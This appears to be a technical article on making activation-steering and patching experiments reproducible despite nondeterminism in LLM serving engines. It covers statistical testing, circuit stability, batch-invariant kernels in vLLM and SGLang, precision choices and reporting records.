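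For each prompt, the experimenter should subtract the baseline from the intervention within each configuration, then average the differences. The bootstrap should resample prompts, keeping all of each prompt's configurations together. Otherwise, it would treat 400 prompts in 15 configurations as 6,000 independent observations, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. If several prompts come from the same article or template, the bootstrap should resample articles or templates instead.

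For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test uses only the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If steering corrects 30 of 200 answers and spoils 10, accuracy rises by 10 points. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The test assumes that the questions are independent, and its result applies only to the configuration the experimenter used.

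### Single items and component rankings

Strong evidence for an average gain does not show which individual answers steering corrected. Some of the 30 corrected answers in the example could have changed because of serving noise. In Khatri's study, the change in accuracy understated the number of changed classifications by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

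For a claim about one question, the steered answer should be right and the baseline answer wrong in every configuration tested. If steering has no effect on a borderline question, and each answer has an independent 50% chance of being right, the question would pass this test in one configuration 25% of the time, but in all of five configurations only about 0.1% of the time. Answers from real configurations may be less independent, so the experimenter should report how many configurations agreed.

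Noise can also change the rankings of attention heads or layers. Suppose two heads have true patching scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and serving noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each. They will appear in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With hundreds of heads, several could lie this close to the cutoff, even if the strongest head always ranks first.

As a baseline, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks single heads by their patching scores in BF16, selects the highest, and tests them together. The joint test shows whether the selected heads work as a set, but not whether another configuration would have selected the same ones. Checking that would require repeating the selection in each configuration.

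Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the selection of circuits is when the data or method changes. A circuit is a set of connections between model components that together produce a behaviour. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half the average score. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

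They then made 100 random resamples of each dataset and used each one to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. If two circuits have 100 connections each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72.

Changing the method could matter even more. In one test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the search combined scores across prompts and which activations it inserted produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting stability over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8.

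Their study did not vary the serving configuration, but the same index can measure its effect. The experimenter would keep the prompts and method fixed, find a circuit in each configuration, and compare the overlap between these circuits to the overlap between circuits found from resampled prompts. If the average index is 0.95 across configurations and 0.56 across resampled prompts, adding prompts will probably improve stability more than changing the serving software. If both indices are low, the experimenter can still report the components that appear in nearly every circuit, but should not treat their exact order as a finding.

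## Choosing and reporting a serving configuration

An experimenter can reduce serving noise by keeping the batch and cache fixed, using higher numerical precision, or using kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The published tests below all used models without interventions, so we can only infer that their results apply to steering or patching.

### Fixing the batch and turning prefix caching off

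The simplest way to get repeatable results is to run one request at a time with prefix caching off. A larger batch also works if it contains the same prompts in the same order every time. Repeated runs should then match bit for bit, unless a kernel is itself nondeterministic, like the cuDNN attention kernel that Lu and colleagues found.

Results can even match across machines. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya reran the llama.cpp tests on another machine with the same type of GPU and the same engine build but a different driver. One run with prefix reuse and one without both matched the earlier runs in every token and reported log-probability on all 80 tasks.

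This method provides no guarantee for other batch sizes, and it is slow. Cooper and colleagues explain that decoding speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory. The GPU must read all the weights to produce one token for a single request, but the same reads produce 32 tokens in a batch of 32.

### FP32 and LayerCast

In FP32, rounding rarely changes the generated tokens, but the logits can still differ slightly because the order of addition isn't fixed. The main drawback is that weights and cached states take twice as much memory as in BF16.

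LayerCast, a method from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy varied about as little with LayerCast as with full FP32 across three batch sizes and two GPU counts. The benchmark scores were therefore stable, but the logits may still have differed.

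LayerCast saves storage but adds work to every forward pass. Cooper and colleagues point out that it writes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix to GPU memory, then reads it back for the multiplication. Their method, ReproFuse, avoids this copy by converting the weights inside the multiplication kernel.

ReproFuse also fixes the order of addition and uses a multiply-add instruction that gives the same bits on every GPU generation, so it is a candidate for comparing runs on different GPU types. However, it replaces only the linear layers, so attention and normalisation would need the same treatment.

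### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels split each sum the same way regardless of how many tokens are in the pass. A matrix multiplication kernel can do this by basing its tile sizes on the dimensions of the weight matrix, which never change, and computing each output's full sum on one core. This may leave some cores idle when the batch is small.

Attention needs another rule, because the number of stored positions grows with the text. LMSYS's post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes kernels in the open-source engine SGLang that fix the size of each group of positions instead of the number of groups. With groups of 256, 1,000 positions always form three groups of 256 and one of 232. When SGLang uses the FlashAttention 3 library, it doesn't split the positions.

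Chunked prefill can still cut a group in two. In an example from the post, two requests have 6,000 tokens each, a pass can hold 8,192 tokens, and each group contains 2,048. Normally, the engine would process the whole first request and 2,192 tokens of the second, ending 144 tokens into the second request's second group. In deterministic mode, it processes only 2,048 tokens of the second request and leaves the rest for the next pass.

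Tensor parallelism adds another sum because the GPUs have to combine their partial results. In 2025, LMSYS reported that SGLang was deterministic on one or two GPUs, but that using more required changes to the kernels that combine results. Two GPUs are easier because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* always round to the same value, while the rounded sum of four partial results can depend on how they are grouped.

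A result that repeats on two GPUs can still differ from the result on one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues address this with TBIK, which Lorup describes as aligning the order of addition across tensor-parallel configurations.

Alignment works because rounding depends on how the additions are grouped. Suppose every configuration computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). One GPU can do all three additions, or two GPUs can compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* separately and then add the results. The rounding is the same either way because the grouping is the same. If the single GPU instead computed ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, its result could differ from that of the two GPUs.

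### The current modes in vLLM and SGLang

Setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The mode's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels it as beta. It supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and some AMD and Intel hardware. The page lists the models the developers tested it on, and others may not work. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that vLLM could not serve Qwen3.8-27B with the mode on.

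Under tensor parallelism, the mode adds the GPUs' results in a fixed order, except for tensors whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes. For those, the engine may change methods with the batch size. A July 2026 edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as turning off the custom kernels for this step, while the newer edition describes it as keeping them on. The same flag can therefore select different kernels in different versions.

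vLLM's code lists FlashAttention and Triton as "decode-invariant" attention backends, with FlashAttention as the best supported. The status of caching is less clear. In August 2026, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), the vLLM developers' list of remaining work, still had prefix caching and speculative decoding under "nice to have".

SGLang's equivalent is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its three most common attention backends (libraries that supply attention kernels) all support CUDA graphs and chunked prefill in this mode. Prefix caching, which SGLang calls the radix cache, works with FlashAttention 3 and Triton but not with FlashInfer.

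In SGLang's deterministic inference mode, the default attention backend depends on the GPU. It is FlashAttention 3 on H100-generation and older NVIDIA GPUs, and FlashInfer or Triton on the newer Blackwell generation. Two teams that run the same command without specifying a backend can therefore use different kernels. The mode also supports seeded random sampling, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. The default seed is 42.

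In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, using BF16 on an H200 GPU. They computed the logits for the same tokens while changing one serving detail at a time. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every logit matched bit for bit.

| Model | Mode and attention backend | Batch (of 296) | Chunk size (of 90) | Prefill or decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
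|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM default | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | vLLM default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
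| Gemma-3-4B | vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test on Llama, but none passed all the tests in any category on Gemma. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Some of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, and with FlashAttention 3, both engines choose the kernel for these layers based partly on the length of the longest sequence in the batch. A long request can therefore change the numerical results for a short one in the same batch.

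SGLang's Triton backend uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, which explains its low count in that column even on Llama. Activations recorded by feeding a generated answer back into the model would therefore differ from those computed during generation, despite the deterministic mode.

Qin and colleagues used random tokens and chose prompt lengths close to the points where engines change how they divide the work, so these counts don't estimate how often ordinary requests would differ.

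Even a model on vLLM's list can give different results when the batch size changes. Lorup tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is on the list, using vLLM 0.24.0 on a B200 GPU with batch-invariant mode on. When prompts were run in pairs, repeated runs matched for all ten prompts. But running each prompt alone and in a pair gave the same tokens for only seven prompts and the same log-probabilities for only six.

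With ten prompts, the true share of changed texts could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Lorup's engine version, GPU and model all differ from those of Qin and colleagues, so the reason for the failure is unclear. By contrast, Matteson's runs with batch-invariant kernels agreed at every token tested. Experimenters should therefore test the mode with their own model and hardware before relying on it.

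### Vosti's proof

Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti and proved, rather than only tested, that two requests with the same prompt and sampling state get bit-identical logits at every output position both reach. This holds regardless of batching, chunking, cache reuse, or whether tokens are processed in prefill or decode, as long as the model and deployment stay the same.

One part of the proof, which covers the engine, shows that every key and value available for reuse equals the one that a fresh prefill of the same tokens would produce. The engine compares the actual tokens before reusing a block, so two different texts with the same hash can't share a block.

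The rest of the proof shows that the GPU kernels process each token with the same operations in the same order, whether the token is alone or in a batch, and whether it is in prefill or decode. The engine chooses its kernel settings at startup and never changes them in response to load.

The proof behind the guarantee assumes that the Triton compiler and the GPU carry out the operations as written. It also assumes that the numbers entering attention are finite, which the engine doesn't check. It covers a single GPU and does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models. The guarantee doesn't apply to comparisons across different number formats, compiler versions or types of GPU.

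The proof covers repeatability but not correctness. Qin and colleagues note that an engine returning zero for every logit would also meet their definition. In their tests, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

### Correcting only the near-ties

Changing from BF16 to FP16 can change a model's output, even though both formats use 16 bits. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, using the same models, prompts and hardware. The generated text differed on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, although repeated runs within each format were bit-identical. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19% of answers changed between correct and incorrect.

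Nearly all the outputs that differed split at a near-tie between the top two logits. TinyLlama-1.1B gave different outputs on 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. The median gap between the top two logits at the split was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

Du and colleagues therefore recomputed the final matrix multiplication in FP32 whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. On an A10G GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points in the cases where it worked best. Recomputing only the top two logits worked equally well. Extending FP32 into earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%.

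The correction did not help at batch sizes of eight or more, where the differences came mainly from earlier layers. It is therefore unsuitable for a large batched steering sweep.

Du and colleagues also exchanged KV caches between BF16 and FP16 runs. From this and three other experiments, they conclude that small differences grow into different tokens mainly at the final matrix. This is compatible with Lorup's cache exchange, in which the continuation always followed the donated cache, because the cache can carry a small difference forward and the final matrix can turn it into a different token when the top tokens are nearly tied.

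Copying a cache from FP16 to BF16 can round its values, and so can patching activations from an FP16 run into a BF16 run.

MarginGate, by Chu, Zhou and Zhang, reduces the effects of batching. According to Lorup and Qin and colleagues, it checks only the steps where the top tokens' scores are close. When a check confirms a mismatch, it also repairs the current token's keys and values so that the error doesn't remain in the cache.

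MarginGate's threshold is meant to keep the generated sequence the same, so the method could help a steering study that scores text. It wouldn't stabilise a patching score calculated from logits, because logits at unchecked steps can still vary.

### What the methods cost

The measurements below come from different models and hardware, so they show the approximate cost of each method but don't rank them precisely.

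| Method | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 for the whole model | 38% more latency | Du and colleagues |
| FP32 for the final matrix at near-ties | Less than 4% more latency | Du and colleagues |
| Early batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Thinking Machines |
| SGLang deterministic mode, FlashInfer or FlashAttention 3 | 24–46% more time | LMSYS |
| SGLang deterministic mode, Triton | 45–55% more time | LMSYS |
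| Vosti, multi-turn sessions | 1.14–2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode | Qin and colleagues |

LMSYS ran its speed tests with prefix caching off. A project with many shared prompts would lose more time than LMSYS measured if it had to turn off prefix caching to use a deterministic mode.

A steering hook that forces eager mode disables CUDA graphs, which could slow a run more than deterministic mode's fixed order of addition does. In SGLang's deterministic mode with FlashInfer, turning CUDA graphs on raised throughput from 442 to 1,246 tokens per second.

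### Whether the guarantees survive a hook

The vLLM and SGLang documentation describes their modes but doesn't mention steering hooks. Any claim about whether the guarantees still hold with a hook is therefore an inference from how the kernels work.

Adding a fixed *αv* should preserve batch invariance, because it has no long sum to reorder. Inserting a fixed saved activation should also preserve it, because the inserted values don't depend on the batch.

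A hook that calculates a sum is riskier. To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from an activation, for instance, the hook computes

*h′ = h − (h · v)v*

and the dot product adds thousands of terms. The kernels that SGLang took from Thinking Machines cover the mean, log-softmax and matrix multiplication. A hook that multiplies *h* by *v* and then calls PyTorch's `sum` would use none of them, so its result might depend on the batch size. Conditional steering that uses a dot product to decide when to act has the same weakness.

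Hooks may also conflict with how an engine compiles the model. For many BF16 models on recent NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM's batch-invariant mode turns off PyTorch's compiler and uses what vLLM calls breakable CUDA graphs. The documentation does not cover whether an ordinary PyTorch hook would run when these graphs are replayed. If the hook needs eager mode, the baseline should run in eager mode too, because batch invariance doesn't guarantee that eager and graph execution give the same results.

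Even when the deterministic mode fixes the arithmetic, the positions an intervention reaches can depend on which other requests are running. In LMSYS's example, a hook on the last position would steer only token 6,000 of the second prompt if that request ran alone, but would also steer token 2,048 if the other request were present. Listing the positions explicitly prevents this.

Prefix caching also remains a problem. Vosti's proof requires stored keys and values to depend only on the model and the tokens. Steering violates this condition, so each arm still needs its own cache.

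Methods that recheck a step have to apply the hook during the check. If MarginGate compared a steered step with an unsteered recomputation, it could treat the effect of steering as an error and undo it. Its threshold might also need recalibrating, because steering can change how often the top tokens have similar scores.

A team can test the complete setup by running steered prompts alone, then in batches with prompts of different lengths, and comparing the logits bit for bit. If the steered logits differ, the team can repeat the test without steering. If the unsteered logits match, the problem probably comes from the hook or the execution mode it requires.

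### Configurations for three jobs

A small patching study can usually run in FP32. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 28 GB at that precision. With 50 prompt pairs and 32 layers, patching one position per layer takes 1,600 forward passes, plus 100 for the clean and corrupted runs. A research library can run these one prompt at a time, which avoids padding, with TF32 off and no cache shared between runs.

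If the model doesn't fit in memory, the next choice is BF16 with a fixed batch and FP32 logits. The clean, corrupted and patched runs should use the same batch size and execution mode. Running a smaller set of prompts in other configurations can then provide the noise floor. If the study makes a claim about a model as deployed in BF16, some of the patching should also run in BF16.

A large steering sweep needs a faster engine because even ten coefficients at four layers with 1,000 prompts produce 40,000 steered answers. The baseline should run in the same engine and through the same hook, with a coefficient of zero. BF16 is the practical choice of precision, and prefix caching should be off unless using a separate cache salt for each setting has passed the checks.

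Batch-invariant kernels are worth using for claims about individual answers, provided they pass the test with the hook attached. They prevent server traffic from changing an answer, so the team can compare the two arms prompt by prompt. Their value is less clear for an average effect. They may add a third or more to the running time, and the result still comes from only one set of kernels. The team might learn more by using that time to repeat part of the sweep in other configurations.

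A team reproducing another group's result on a different engine shouldn't expect bitwise identical outputs, because each engine's mode fixes its own order of addition and these orders may differ. If the original software still runs, the team should first use it to reproduce a few saved outputs, on the same type of GPU if possible. The team can then run the unsteered baseline on the new engine and compare logits on the original tokens.

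The team should add the intervention only after that comparison, and should use the original list of positions. Both runs should use the same number format, and repeating both in FP32 can help explain any remaining gap. The result is reproduced if the effect agrees within the uncertainty of both experiments, even if individual texts differ.

### The record to publish

Lorup's release is a useful example of what to report. It records the software and driver versions, GPU, number format, attention software, batch, decoding settings and checksums of the model files, and it includes token IDs and scores for each question. Readers can therefore recalculate the reported statistics, but they can't repeat the full run because the release doesn't include the fine-tuned model.

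An intervention study needs the same information plus the exact edit and its checks. Here is an invented record for a steering run:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with checksums of the weights and tokenizer |
| Software | vLLM 0.28.0, with the exact versions of PyTorch, CUDA, the GPU driver and the steering plug-in |
| Hardware | One H200, tensor parallelism 1 |
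| Number formats | Weights, activations and cache in BF16, logits in FP32, TF32 off |
| Kernels | FlashAttention 3, batch-invariant mode on, eager mode |
| Batches | At most 32 requests, chunked prefill off, submission order saved |
| Cache | KV cache on, prefix caching off, no external cache, no reused tokens in any request |
| Decoding | Greedy, at most 512 new tokens |
| Intervention | Add 4*v* to the output of `model.layers[9]` at prompt tokens 12–40 and every generated token that the model processes, with a checksum of *v* |
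| Tokens | IDs for every prompt and answer |
| Checks | No-op bit-identical on 50 of 50 prompts, steered logits bit-identical alone and in a batch on 50 of 50, largest FP32 logit gap from the slow reference 0.0003 |
| Noise floor | Standard deviation of the effect across six configurations, 0.03 logits |

A patching record would replace the intervention entry with the source and target runs, the layer and component, and the position in each run. It also needs the direction of the patch, the exact formula for the score and the minimum allowed denominator.

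Reported configuration values should come from the running program wherever possible. Patodiya found that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cached state in place. On the interface Patodiya used, vLLM 0.11.0 left the count of reused tokens empty, so Patodiya had to use the engine's log as evidence of reuse. An entry such as "default attention" is too vague, because the default can change with the GPU or the engine version.

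Saving every logit is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one position takes 512 kB in FP32, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take 256 GB. A team can instead save the few logits that enter the score, along with a checksum of each full logit vector. Comparing checksums shows whether two runs match exactly, and if they don't, the saved logits show how large the difference is.
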